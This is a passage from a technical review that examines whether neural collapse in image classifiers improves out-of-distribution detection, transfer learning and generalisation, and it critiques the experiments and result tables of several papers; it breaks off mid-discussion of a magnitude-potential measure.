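| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2 / 31.7 | 65.7 / 51.4 | – | – |
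| Energy | 61.3 / 41.7 | 68.6 / 38.4 | – | – |
| KNN | 34.0 / 24.3 | 70.9 / 34.1 | 51.6 / 22.8 | 87.0 / 68.2 |
| ViM | 44.8 / 25.1 | 71.4 / 24.7 | 44.5 / 20.8 | 87.1 / 68.5 |
| Scale | 84.9 / 63.7 | 59.8 / 18.4 | 38.6 / 19.7 | 83.2 / 69.5 |
| NECO | 67.6 / 40.5 | 63.7 / 36.2 | – | – |
| NCI | 47.7 / 30.5 | 63.6 / 23.0 | 40.3 / 21.0 | 78.8 / 57.2 |

NCI comes first only on Swin v2, but it doesn't do badly in any column, whereas Scale does very badly on CIFAR-10. Liu and Qin present this consistency as NCI's main strength. NECO looks weaker here than in its own paper. On CIFAR-10, energy beats it on near inputs, and the plain softmax score beats it on both near and far inputs.

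Inputs that resemble the training data are also hard for NCI. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it wrongly accepted 26% of SVHN images, compared with 74% for the softmax score, but it wrongly accepted 85% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66% for softmax. This may be because a truck that the network processes much like a pickup truck lands near the classifier vector for pickup trucks, so a score based on closeness to that vector counts it as familiar.

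EPA had the largest lead over its rivals. Its average FPR95 was 36.7% on RepVGG (a convolutional network), 40.3% on a ResNet-50d and 18.6% on a Swin transformer. KNN, ViM and energy did no better than 48.6%, 52.6% and 31.0% on the same networks. However, three of the four test sets contain mostly images very unlike the training data. On the fourth, ImageNet-O, a set of images selected to fool detectors, KNN did about one point better than EPA on both convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues did not compare EPA with NECO or NCI.

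### A comparison by outsiders

Authors usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so comparisons by people without a detector to promote are more reliable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 detectors, including NECO and NCI but not EPA. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned ViTs on four small image datasets, and grouped the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's features. They ranked the detectors by how many errors remain as a user accepts more inputs, and looked for groups of top detectors with no statistically significant differences between them.

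On the VGG networks, the energy score and the largest class score were most consistently among the best detectors for near inputs. Geometric detectors led for far inputs, most often CTM, which takes the cosine between a feature and the closest classifier vector, and fDBD, which measures distance to the decision boundaries. NECO and NCI were among the leaders less often. This fits the earlier pattern that geometry helps most with far inputs, and suggests that a plain cosine to the classifier vectors provides much of the benefit.

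On the ViTs, no single family of detectors performed best on near out-of-distribution inputs. On more distant ones, the best detectors were mostly those that measure what lies outside the main subspace, such as ViM.

How a network was trained may matter as much as the detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* evaluated 21 detectors on 54 ResNet-50s trained differently on ImageNet, and found that higher accuracy did not imply better detection. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, no detector in that comparison was best for every training recipe.

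### Whether more collapse means better detection

If these detectors work because of neural collapse, they should gain most on the most collapsed networks, a view Ben Ammar and colleagues shared. Their ViT had lower collapse measures than their ResNet-18, meaning stronger collapse, and much better detection. They suggested that stronger collapse might also explain the ViT's lead over other transformers, but called for further tests.

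The networks being compared differ in much more than collapse. The ViT was larger and had been pretrained on a far bigger image collection, which could have taught it to recognise some of the "unfamiliar" inputs. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because a ViT trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch still had an FPR95 of 13.9% on CIFAR-100 images, against 57.8% for the ResNet-18. That is surprising for a network with only 72% classification accuracy. Model size may also matter. For simple least-squares classifiers, *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) shows that the risk on unfamiliar inputs peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples.

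Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, by contrast, found that their ViTs were less collapsed than their VGG networks, especially on NC3, where the misalignment between class means and classifier vectors was 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViTs and 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGGs. Transformers therefore don't always collapse more, so greater collapse can't be a general explanation for why detectors work well on them.

Liu and Qin say explicitly that NCI does not need full collapse. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it reached an AUROC of 94.4% against SVHN after only 50 epochs of training, compared with 91.3% for the softmax score. On their two main networks, NCI's cone score beat softmax by 0.6 points of AUROC for CIFAR-10 and by 2.9 for ImageNet, where the classes cluster less tightly. This does not support the idea that collapse increases the gain, but a comparison of two networks trained on different data cannot settle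 the question.

The broadest evidence comes from Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who compared every pair of networks trained with the same method. They calculated how much each pair differed in eight measures of collapse and in how the detectors ranked. The two differences correlated at between 0.37 and 0.70, and the link remained after they controlled for accuracy on the original task. Detectors therefore tend to rank similarly on networks with similar geometry, though the correlation doesn't show how well any detector performs.

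They also used the collapse measures to choose detectors. They fitted a model on the VGG networks and used it to shortlist about eight detectors for each new ResNet-18. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between CTM, the strongest single choice, and the best available detector. Much of that advantage comes from having eight attempts, but random shortlists of the same size did worse. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did about as well as the model's.

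In the fitted model, CTM was associated with tight collapse and close alignment between class means and classifier vectors, while NCI was associated with networks where the two differ. The NCI result is hard to reconcile with the method's derivation, which relies on that alignment (NC3).

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that strong collapse concentrates the features' variation in so few directions that detectors miss geometrically simple unfamiliar inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that their correlations may not be causal, and suggest testing this by training networks with controlled degrees of collapse. Such training has given conflicting results so far. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that stronger collapse improves detection, while *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that a loss forcing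 classes into compact clusters made detection worse.

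## Does strengthening collapse improve detection, and does it harm transfer?

NECO, NCI and EPA all work on networks that are already trained. Testing whether collapse itself helps detection requires training copies of a network to different degrees of collapse and comparing how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. Stronger collapse may harm transfer, because features that lose their variation within each class can lose detail that a new task needs.

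### Features of fixed length

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added L2 normalisation to a ResNet, dividing each last-layer feature vector by its length before passing it to the final layer. Every feature then has length 1, so the network cannot lower its loss by making features longer. It has to turn them towards the right classifier vector or lengthen the classifier vectors. After 60 epochs, nearly all the collapse measures showed stronger collapse than in ordinary networks after 350, possibly because of this constraint.

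The detector fits Gaussians to the training features and scores a new image by its density under them. Training used no unfamiliar images. The benchmark was Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, an existing method that trains for 350 epochs. After 60 epochs, the normalised ResNet-18s had a higher average AUROC than the benchmark, and the worst of them scored 4.7 points higher than the benchmark's worst model, but classification accuracy was 0.8 points lower. For ResNet-50, after 100 epochs, the worst model's AUROC was 2.4 points higher, but the average was one point lower.

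Faster collapse may explain the gain, but so may the normalisation itself, because the method also normalises features at test time. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein normalised the features of networks that were already trained, and this improved detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance (the distance from a class mean, measured relative to the spread in each direction). They argue that this helped because feature lengths had varied too much to fit the Gaussian assumption behind that distance. The detector of Haas and colleagues also relies on Gaussians, so some of its gain may come from normalisation rather than collapse.

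### Training directly on the collapse measures

A second experiment avoids this problem. Haas and colleagues started with 15 ordinary ResNet-18s, without normalisation, that had been trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. They trained two copies of each for 20 more epochs at the same learning rates, one on a loss built from the collapse measures, without cross-entropy, and the other on cross-entropy as before.

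After two epochs, AUROC had risen by an average of 3.8 points with the collapse loss and 0.8 points with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy copies never gained more than 1.7 points on average. But the advantage didn't last, because nearly all the networks trained on the collapse loss began to get worse after five epochs, even though they were still collapsing.

To see why, Haas and colleagues ranked all the test images by score and counted each unfamiliar one in the top 10,000 as an error, since there were 10,000 familiar test images. Within 20 epochs, the collapse loss had added more than 500 errors, because the unfamiliar images were moving into the class clusters along with the familiar ones. The same thing happened much more slowly under cross-entropy, where training the normalised networks for 150 epochs instead of 60 added only about 54 errors.

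This is good evidence that more collapse can improve detection, since the paired copies differed only in their loss. But the networks were stopped well short of full training, and the collapse loss may have achieved in two epochs what ordinary training achieves later. Over 350 epochs of ordinary training, AUROC rose as the angles between class means became more equal, and the correlation between AUROC and the measure of inequality was −0.89. That correlation mostly reflects the early epochs. After epoch 150, further collapse was associated with slightly lower AUROC. The amount of collapse also did not predict which of the 15 networks would reach the highest AUROC.

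### Freeing the length from collapse

A year later, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, gave nearly the opposite explanation for the benefit of normalisation. They still normalise features during training, but score a test image by the length of its feature vector before normalisation, taking a longer vector to mean that the image is more like the training data.

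Their argument starts from NC2, which requires the class means to have equal length. An ordinary network approaches this by giving all images features of similar length, whether familiar or not, so length reveals little about an image. With normalisation, the loss depends only on a feature's direction. Its gradient $g$ is therefore perpendicular to the feature $h$, and a step of size $\eta$ gives

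$$\|h-\eta g\|^2=\|h\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2 .$$

Each step makes the feature longer, so the features that training has moved the most should end up longest. This reasoning is approximate, because the optimiser moves the network's weights and not the features directly. But Haas and colleagues found that the longest features had changed most during training. They suggest that these features belong to images with common, and therefore familiar, visual traits.

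The table shows AUROC with feature length as the score, first for networks trained without normalisation and then for networks trained with it. The CIFAR column uses the CIFAR dataset that the network was not trained on, or CIFAR-100 if the network was trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training data and network | SVHN | CIFAR | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.8 → 97.4 | 81.0 → 88.7 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
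| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 82.1 → 88.4 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 88.2 → 89.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 83.0 → 91.1 | 73.2 → 77.1 | 74.2 → 74.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.7 → 85.4 | 63.5 → 62.0 | 46.5 → 39.9 |

The gains are large on house numbers (SVHN) and smaller on images closer to the training data. On TinyImageNet, normalisation made detection of CIFAR-100 slightly worse and lowered accuracy by more than six points. The figures without normalisation also understate how well ordinary networks can detect unfamiliar images, because length is a poor score for them. In Liu and Qin's experiments, the plain softmax score reached an AUROC of 91.3% against SVHN on an ordinary ResNet-18.

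Haas and colleagues say that their method does not need neural collapse. If they are right, normalisation helps here because it lets feature lengths vary where collapse would make them equal. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports a related problem with logit normalisation, which fixes the length of the score vector. Under that method the features collapse, though not necessarily into a simplex, and the paper reports that adding a distance-aware term to the loss improves many detectors.

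### Pushing unfamiliar features out of the way

If collapse risks drawing unfamiliar images into the class clusters, training could push those images elsewhere. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by training with auxiliary unfamiliar images. They used 300,000 random images from 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR, and a subset of the larger ImageNet-21k for ImageNet. The test images come from different datasets, but the method still uses information from unfamiliar images that the detectors of Haas and colleagues lack.

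Their starting point is outlier exposure, an older method that trains a network to give every class the same probability on auxiliary images. They add two losses, where $u$ is the unit-length feature of an auxiliary image, $v$ that of a training image of class $y$, and $\hat w_k$ the unit-length classifier vector of class $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=\frac1K\sum_{k}\bigl|\langle u,\hat w_k\rangle\bigr|,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{clu}}=-\langle v,\hat w_y\rangle .$$

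The separation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}$ is zero when the unfamiliar feature is perpendicular to every classifier vector. Ben Ammar and colleagues observed a similar property, which they call NC5, for the average unfamiliar feature, but here training imposes perpendicularity on the feature of each auxiliary image. The clustering loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clu}}$ pulls familiar features towards their own classifier vectors, which strengthens collapse.

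Under exact collapse, the separation loss and outlier exposure have almost the same effect on unfamiliar features. Outlier exposure trains for equal class probabilities, which require equal class scores. If the biases are equal, an unfamiliar feature must therefore have the same inner product with every classifier vector. The vectors of a simplex sum to zero, so these inner products do too, and each must be zero. However, a very short feature pointing towards one class also gives nearly equal scores, so outlier exposure barely penalises it. The separation loss does penalise it, because that loss depends only on direction.

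Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet on each CIFAR dataset with different combinations of the losses. The figures are FPR95 averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

| Losses, besides cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.4 | 37.8 |
| Outlier exposure, clustering | 3.6 | 39.9 |
| Outlier exposure, separation | 2.7 | 33.3 |
| All three | 2.5 | 29.5 |

Strengthening collapse worsened detection on its own but improved it when combined with the separation loss. Wu and colleagues explain that the clustering loss controls only the features of familiar images. That explains why detection didn't improve, but not the two-point drop on CIFAR-100. Unfamiliar images moving into the clusters, as in the experiment by Haas and colleagues, would explain the drop. The result of *Don't Collapse Your Features* fits the same pattern.

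Most of the improvement over ordinary training on CIFAR-100 comes from the auxiliary images. The best detector on an ordinarily trained network, the energy score, had an FPR95 of 62.8%. Outlier exposure cut this by 25 points, the separation loss by another 4.5 and the clustering loss by a further 3.8. Contrastive training, which needs no auxiliary images, lowered FPR95 to 45.2% with its best detector. On ImageNet, the two new losses lowered FPR95 from 59.7% to 56.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 57.5% to 56.9% for a ViT.

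The method also needs spare dimensions. If the classifier vectors of 100 classes span a 64-dimensional feature space, no direction is perpendicular to all of them. On a narrower network with 64 features, the gain over outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 shrank from 8.3 points to 2.2.

### Separate features for detection and transfer

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tested detection and transfer on the same networks. They argue that collapse helps detection but harms transfer, so no single set of features can serve both. They therefore split the network into an encoder, whose features they use for transfer, and a small projector on top, whose features they use for detection. A trainable linear classifier follows the projector. They trained without unfamiliar images.

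To limit collapse in the encoder, they add an entropy regulariser to the loss. The differential entropy of a distribution, $-\int p\log p$, falls to minus infinity as each class shrinks to a point, so keeping the entropy high prevents full collapse. The distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour gives an estimate of the entropy. For a batch of $N$ images with encoder features $z_n$ scaled to unit length, the regulariser is

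$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{n}\log\min_{i\neq n}\|z_n-z_i\| ,$$

with a weight of 0.05 relative to the cross-entropy. It grows without limit as two features approach each other. A batch of 512 images from 100 classes has about five images per class, so once clusters form, an image's nearest neighbour usually belongs to its own class and the regulariser mostly spreads out images within classes. The encoder also uses group normalisation, which rescales each image's activations separately, instead of batch normalisation, which uses statistics from the whole batch.

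To encourage collapse in the projector, they freeze its two layers as simplex ETFs and normalise its output to unit length. The first layer expands 512 features to 2,048 and the second reduces them back to 512, with a ReLU in between.

The number of vectors in each layer here equals its output width and is unrelated to the 100 classes, unlike in the fixed ETF classifier from the work on rare classes, where each vector belongs to one class. A frozen square layer of this kind removes one direction and otherwise preserves distances up to scale, so it does not force the class means into a simplex. The expanding layer cannot be an exact simplex ETF, because 2,048 such vectors need 2,047 dimensions and the encoder outputs only 512.

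Harun, Gallardo and Kanan trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 127,000 training images. They tested on eight other datasets: CIFAR-100, STL-10, flowers, birds, aircraft, pets, artistic renditions of ImageNet objects (ImageNet-R), and NINCO, a set built to exclude ImageNet's classes. Each served as unfamiliar data for detection and as a new task for a linear probe. The detector was the energy score, which should be higher for familiar inputs. (The paper prints its formula with a minus sign in front, which would reverse the ranking.)

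The table gives averages over the eight datasets. Detection error is FPR95, and transfer error is the share of new images that the linear probe misclassifies. Each cell gives the encoder's value first, then the projector's.

| Network | NC1 value | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.175 / 0.393 | 87.62 / 65.10 | 41.85 / 66.36 |
| ResNet18 | 1.762 / 0.341 | 86.17 / 69.70 | 47.72 / 63.08 |
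| ResNet34 | 0.737 / 0.252 | 85.06 / 70.52 | 50.65 / 61.60 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.769 / 2.748 | 90.89 / 83.16 | 52.63 / 63.53 |
| ViT-Small | 1.610 / 0.822 | 91.37 / 82.14 | 51.05 / 62.61 |

In all five networks, the projector was more collapsed, detected unfamiliar inputs better and transferred worse. When one network is needed for both detection and transfer, taking the features for each from a different layer works better than using the same layer for both.

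The averages combine very different results across datasets. On VGG17, using the projector instead of the encoder cut detection error from 98% to 48% on CIFAR-100 and from 82% to 42% on flowers. On aircraft, the error was 99% or higher at both layers, which is worse than random, perhaps because ImageNet-100 has a class for airplane wings.

Some of the "unfamiliar" images also belong to training classes. Boxers and Chihuahuas are in both Pets and ImageNet-100, and STL-10 contains dogs, cats and monkeys, while ImageNet-100 includes several kinds of these animals. A perfect detector should accept many of these images, but the test counts each acceptance as an error.

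### Depth and the near-random baseline

Comparing a network's encoder and projector does not isolate the effect of collapse, because the two layers differ in other ways too. The projector processes the encoder's features further, and its output feeds a classifier trained together with it. The encoder has no class scores, so computing its energy score requires an added classifier.

The same problem affects the correlations across layers. In VGG17, the NC1 value correlated with detection error at 0.77 and with transfer error at −0.60, so more collapsed layers detected better and transferred worse. But later layers are both more collapsed and better at recognising the training classes. The energy score is calculated from class scores, which are unreliable in an early layer that cannot tell those classes apart. This would produce the correlation with detection even if collapse had no effect.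 Depth may also explain the correlation with transfer, because networks lose transferable detail in their late layers (the tunnel effect).

Ordinary networks without the projector or the regulariser had detection errors of 94.92% for VGG17, 97.40% for ResNet18 and 90.17% for ViT-Tiny. The new design reduced these by 29.8, 27.7 and 7.0 points. But a random score gives an error of 95%, so the two convolutional baselines had essentially no ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. The energy score usually does much better than this, as it did in Liu and Qin's tests on the full ImageNet. The large improvements therefore show that the new design avoids some failure in these baselines, but they do not show that it would improve a baseline that works.

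Label smoothing may contribute to the failure. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan used a smoothing of 0.1 in all their networks. With 100 classes, this makes the target probability 0.901 for the correct class and 0.001 for each of the others. A network meets these targets when the correct class scores $\ln 901\approx 6.8$ above the rest, and a larger gap raises the loss. Smoothing therefore limits how far the class scores of familiar inputs can stand out, while training does not limit the scores of unfamiliar inputs. However, the networks with projectors used the same smoothing and detected far better, so smoothing alone cannot cause the failure. Training the baselines without smoothing would show how much it matters.

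### Stronger collapse without better detection

The paper's ablations are a better test because they change one part of the VGG17 design at a time. The table below lists them from most to least collapsed. NC1 is measured at the projector or, in the ordinary network, at the last layer before the classifier.

| Version of VGG17 | NC1 value | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier also frozen as a simplex | 0.088 | 69.49 |
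| No entropy regulariser | 0.260 | 67.46 |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73 |
| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.47 |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37 |
| Default design | 0.393 | 65.10 |
| Entropy regulariser twice as strong | 0.428 | 65.87 |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.84 |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00 |
| No L2 normalisation | 0.579 | 68.93 |
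| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.92 |

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan emphasise the comparisons in which freezing the projector or normalising its output gave both stronger collapse and better detection. However, all five versions with stronger collapse than the default were worse at detection. Across the ten versions with a projector, the rank correlation between NC1 and detection error is only 0.07. The tables don't report variation between random seeds, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but a strong effect of NC1 should still be visible.

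NC2 does not explain the differences well either. Under the paper's formula, a classifier frozen as a simplex ETF should have an NC2 of exactly zero, but the table reports 0.702 for that version. The measurement may have used a different classifier.

Having a two-layer projector matters most in these runs. A trainable one with no imposed geometry reduced detection error from 94.92% in the ordinary network to 74.00%, and freezing it removed another 8.9 points. With a one-layer projector, detection error was no lower at the projector (87.37%) than at the encoder (86.55%), even though NC1 fell from 1.673 at the encoder to 0.375 at the projector. A single linear layer adds little that the encoder's features did not already contain, while two layers with a ReLU between them can change how familiar and unfamiliar features are arranged.

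ViT-Tiny is another exception. The new design lowered its detection error from 90.17% to 83.16%, but its NC1 value rose from 2.467 to 2.748, which means collapse became slightly weaker by this measure. Stronger collapse, as measured by NC1, therefore can't explain the improvement.

### Less collapse in the encoder

The evidence on transfer is somewhat stronger. In a smaller experiment, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan trained VGG17 without a projector on ten ImageNet classes and varied the weight of the entropy regulariser.

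| Weight of the regulariser | Error on the ten training classes | Average transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 77.8 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 68.9 |
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 67.9 |
| 0.6 | 12.0 | 65.2 |
| 1.0 | 12.8 | 65.0 |

Transfer improved at every step, mostly at the first, while accuracy on the original classes declined. Only one setting changed, and a related run on the same ten classes confirmed that the regulariser weakens collapse. This agrees with Li and colleagues' 2023 finding that preventing some within-class collapse helps transfer. However, ten source classes is an extreme case. The regulariser also raised the features' effective rank, a measure of how many directions they use, from about 2,200 to 4,800. The benefit may come from this greater variety rather than specifically from wider classes.

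With 100 classes, the effect was smaller. Adding the regulariser to the full VGG17 design raised the encoder's NC1 value from 1.308 to 2.175 and lowered transfer error by 2.7 points. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation raised NC1 by a similar amount, from 1.401 to 2.175, but lowered transfer error by 10.1 points. Most of that gain must come from something other than the change in NC1.

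Other versions had weak collapse and poor transfer. With squared error, the encoder's NC1 value was close to the default's (2.267 versus 2.175), but its transfer error was much higher (59.6% versus 41.9%). Freezing the final classifier as a simplex raised the encoder's NC1 to 3.794, and transfer error was still 57.4%. In ViT-Tiny, the new design more than doubled the NC1 value of the features used for transfer, from 2.467 to 5.769, but transfer error barely changed (52.68% to 52.63%).

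### Whether the two goals conflict

If the trade-off is real, weakening collapse at a given layer should improve transfer and worsen detection. The ImageNet-100 runs with three strengths of the entropy regulariser can test this because they use the same architecture and layer.

| Layer and weight of the regulariser | NC1 value | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 0 | 1.308 | 90.83 | 44.56 |
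| Encoder, 0.05 | 2.175 | 87.62 | 41.85 |
| Encoder, 0.1 | 2.861 | 87.85 | 42.62 |
| Projector, 0 | 0.260 | 67.46 | 61.99 |
| Projector, 0.05 | 0.393 | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| Projector, 0.1 | 0.428 | 65.87 | 67.88 |

The expected trade-off did not appear in either layer. In the encoder, the first increase in the regulariser weakened collapse and improved both detection and transfer, and the second made both slightly worse. In the projector, weaker collapse went with worse transfer and slightly better detection, the opposite of the prediction. Replacing batch normalisation also weakened collapse in the encoder and improved both transfer and detection (from 93.90% to 87.62%, where lower is better).

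The trade-off between detection and transfer that Harun, Gallardo and Kanan found is therefore mainly a difference between layers. Late layers suit detection and earlier ones suit transfer, but changing the amount of collapse within one layer did not improve one ability while harming the other.

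## Does collapse cause better accuracy on new examples of the same classes?

The original claim for neural collapse was about new images from the training classes, whereas transfer and OOD detection involve inputs from outside those classes. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues wrote that the collapsed geometry "confers important benefits, including better generalization performance", meaning better accuracy on new examples of the training classes. If they were right, collapse would be worth encouraging in almost any classifier.

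### The gains after zero training error

As evidence, they compare each network's test accuracy at the first epoch with no training errors and at the last epoch of training. Collapse deepened between those epochs. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
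| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases, with a median gain of 0.35 points. All three falls were on the datasets with the most classes. On ImageNet, the ResNet went from 65.41% to 64.45% and the DenseNet from 65.04% to 62.38%, a drop far too large to be sampling noise on a test set of that size. Several of the gains are small enough to be chance. An accuracy of 90% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.3 points, though comparing two checkpoints on the same images is somewhat less noisy.

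The design also favours the last epoch. Papyan and colleagues chose each learning rate, out of 10 or 25, by its final test accuracy, so the selection favoured the final figure over the earlier one. They also cut the learning rate tenfold twice during training. Such a cut often raises test accuracy by itself, and if one came after training error reached zero, its effect would count towards the gain.

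More fundamentally, no run held collapse fixed while training continued, so any of the other late changes could have raised accuracy.

### Collapsed networks that generalise badly

Collapse is not sufficient for good accuracy on new examples. Zhu and colleagues' networks collapsed even when trained on random labels. With ten equally common random labels, no classifier's expected accuracy on new images can exceed 10%, however tightly its training examples cluster. Hui and colleagues note that one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training set and behaves like a random function on everything else.

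In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks that collapse equally well on real rather than random labels also generalise equally well. They froze the final layer as a simplex ETF and trained each network ten times with the same random seed. Between runs they changed only the simplex, either by rotating it or by reassigning its vectors to different classes. They used a ResNet32, a VGG11 and a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every run reached 100% training accuracy and almost zero loss, yet test accuracy varied noticeably. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that some arrangements suit the data better, such as those that place cats closer to dogs than to vehicles.

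That explanation cannot apply to an exact simplex, where every pair of classes is equally far apart. Reassigning the vectors of a simplex to different classes has the same effect as rotating or reflecting the whole simplex. In these networks, an added linear layer with weights $A$ produces the last-layer features. If $Q$ is the rotation or reflection, the class scores change from $W A\,g(x)$ to $W Q^\top A\,g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the input to that layer. Gradient descent then follows exactly the path it would have taken with the original simplex and initial weights $Q^\top A$. Random initial weights have almost no preferred direction, so the ten runs are much like ten runs with a different random seed for that layer.

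The argument doesn't cover the runs with 6 feature dimensions for ten classes and 64 for a hundred, which are too few for the simplex. In those runs, some classes lie closer together than others, so the assignment could matter. For the exact simplex, the experiment shows that equally collapsed networks can differ in accuracy, but not that the simplex's orientation causes the difference.

### Spread on training and test images

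A collapsed network can still make many errors because its test features differ from its training features. Hui and colleagues found this gap in other networks and datasets besides their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They compared the relative within-class variance of training and test images for ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on five image datasets.

Training variance fell towards zero in many of these settings, though not for VGG on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. Test variance did not become negligible in any of them, so Hui and colleagues call collapse an optimisation phenomenon rather than a generalisation one.

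Hui and colleagues also found in a VGG11 on FashionMNIST that test features became tighter and training features looser as the training set grew. Accuracy improved too, so across these networks weaker training collapse went with better accuracy. The extra data explains the better accuracy, and the training features were looser partly because training stopped when the loss reached $10^{-6}$. Hui and colleagues expect the training variance to reach zero for every dataset size if training continues indefinitely.

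Tighter test features accompanied better accuracy, but Hui and colleagues caution against treating them as its cause. A network whose test features scatter widely will put many of them on the wrong side of a decision boundary, so making fewer errors already entails some reduction in test variance.

### Training that never repeats an example

Collapse on the training set is not necessary for good accuracy either. Hui and colleagues point to networks trained for less than one epoch, which see each example at most once. Each training example is as new to such a network as a test image, and the network cannot return to examples it has already fitted to collapse their features. Earlier work by Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks trained this way can match the accuracy of networks that fit their training set completely.

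The comparison shows that good accuracy is possible without training collapse. However, a network that never repeats an example needs far more data for the same number of training steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether collapse helps someone who has only 50,000 images and must reuse them.

Large language models are often trained in roughly this way, on huge collections of text with little repetition. Predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is a classification task, with the vocabulary as its classes, but it differs from image classification in almost every respect that the theory of collapse relies on:

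- The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the features have dimensions, so no simplex ETF fits.
- Some tokens are thousands of times as common as others.
- The same context can precede different tokens, so a model cannot reach zero training error.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024), by Robert Wu and Vardan Papyan, studies neural collapse in language models, and Han and colleagues cite it among the papers that have observed the pattern late in training. A correlation between collapse and accuracy across language models would not by itself show that collapse improves accuracy. Larger models trained for longer on more text predict better for many reasons, and the same changes could also make their features cluster more tightly.

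### Preventing collapse on purpose

A better test is to change the degree of collapse while holding the data fixed, for example by changing the optimiser. When Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from Adam to AdamW, validation accuracy hardly changed although NC2 and NC3 deteriorated. Their theorems suggest that stopping too early doesn't fully explain the deterioration. For a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, they proved that weight decay applied directly to the weights, as in AdamW, rules out convergence to a collapsed solution, whereas weight decay applied through the gradient can allow it. But some of their AdamW runs still had very low NC1 values, so the result is more informative about the angles (NC2) and the alignment (NC3) than about the shrinkage of each class (NC1).

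Han and colleagues targeted the clustering directly by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that rewards a high NCC, their CDNV-like measure of spread. The network kept its accuracy, and they report that networks encouraged to collapse generalised equally well. The result held over three random seeds, but only under particular conditions.

| Strength of the anti-collapse term | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
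|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | Training unstable, validation accuracy below 60% | Training unstable |
| $10^{-3}$ | NCC rises, accuracy unchanged | NCC does not rise |
| $10^{-4}$ | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |

Only one strength of the anti-collapse term worked, and only on networks trained without data augmentation, whose validation accuracy was about 78%. With augmentation and a version of the architecture better suited to small images, accuracy reached 94%, but the term could no longer prevent collapse. The demonstration therefore comes from a network much less accurate than a ResNet-18 can be on CIFAR-10. That network was also trained without weight decay, unlike most of the networks in which researchers have studied collapse.

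NCC is another weak point, because it rises when classes spread out, when class means move closer together, or both. It also counts spread in every direction of the feature space, while the network's ten classifier vectors span at most ten of the 512 feature dimensions. Scatter in the remaining dimensions would raise NCC without changing any class score. The anti-collapse term may have raised NCC this way, leaving the features tightly clustered in the directions that the classifier uses. The angles between class means did move away from those of a simplex, but movement of the means along unused directions could also cause that.

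A more recent run fits this suspicion. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same anti-collapse term. They were testing a measure of how well a set of points $X$ covers a location $z$:

$$\rho(z,X)=\sum_{x\in X} e^{-t\,\|x-z\|}\,w(x).$$

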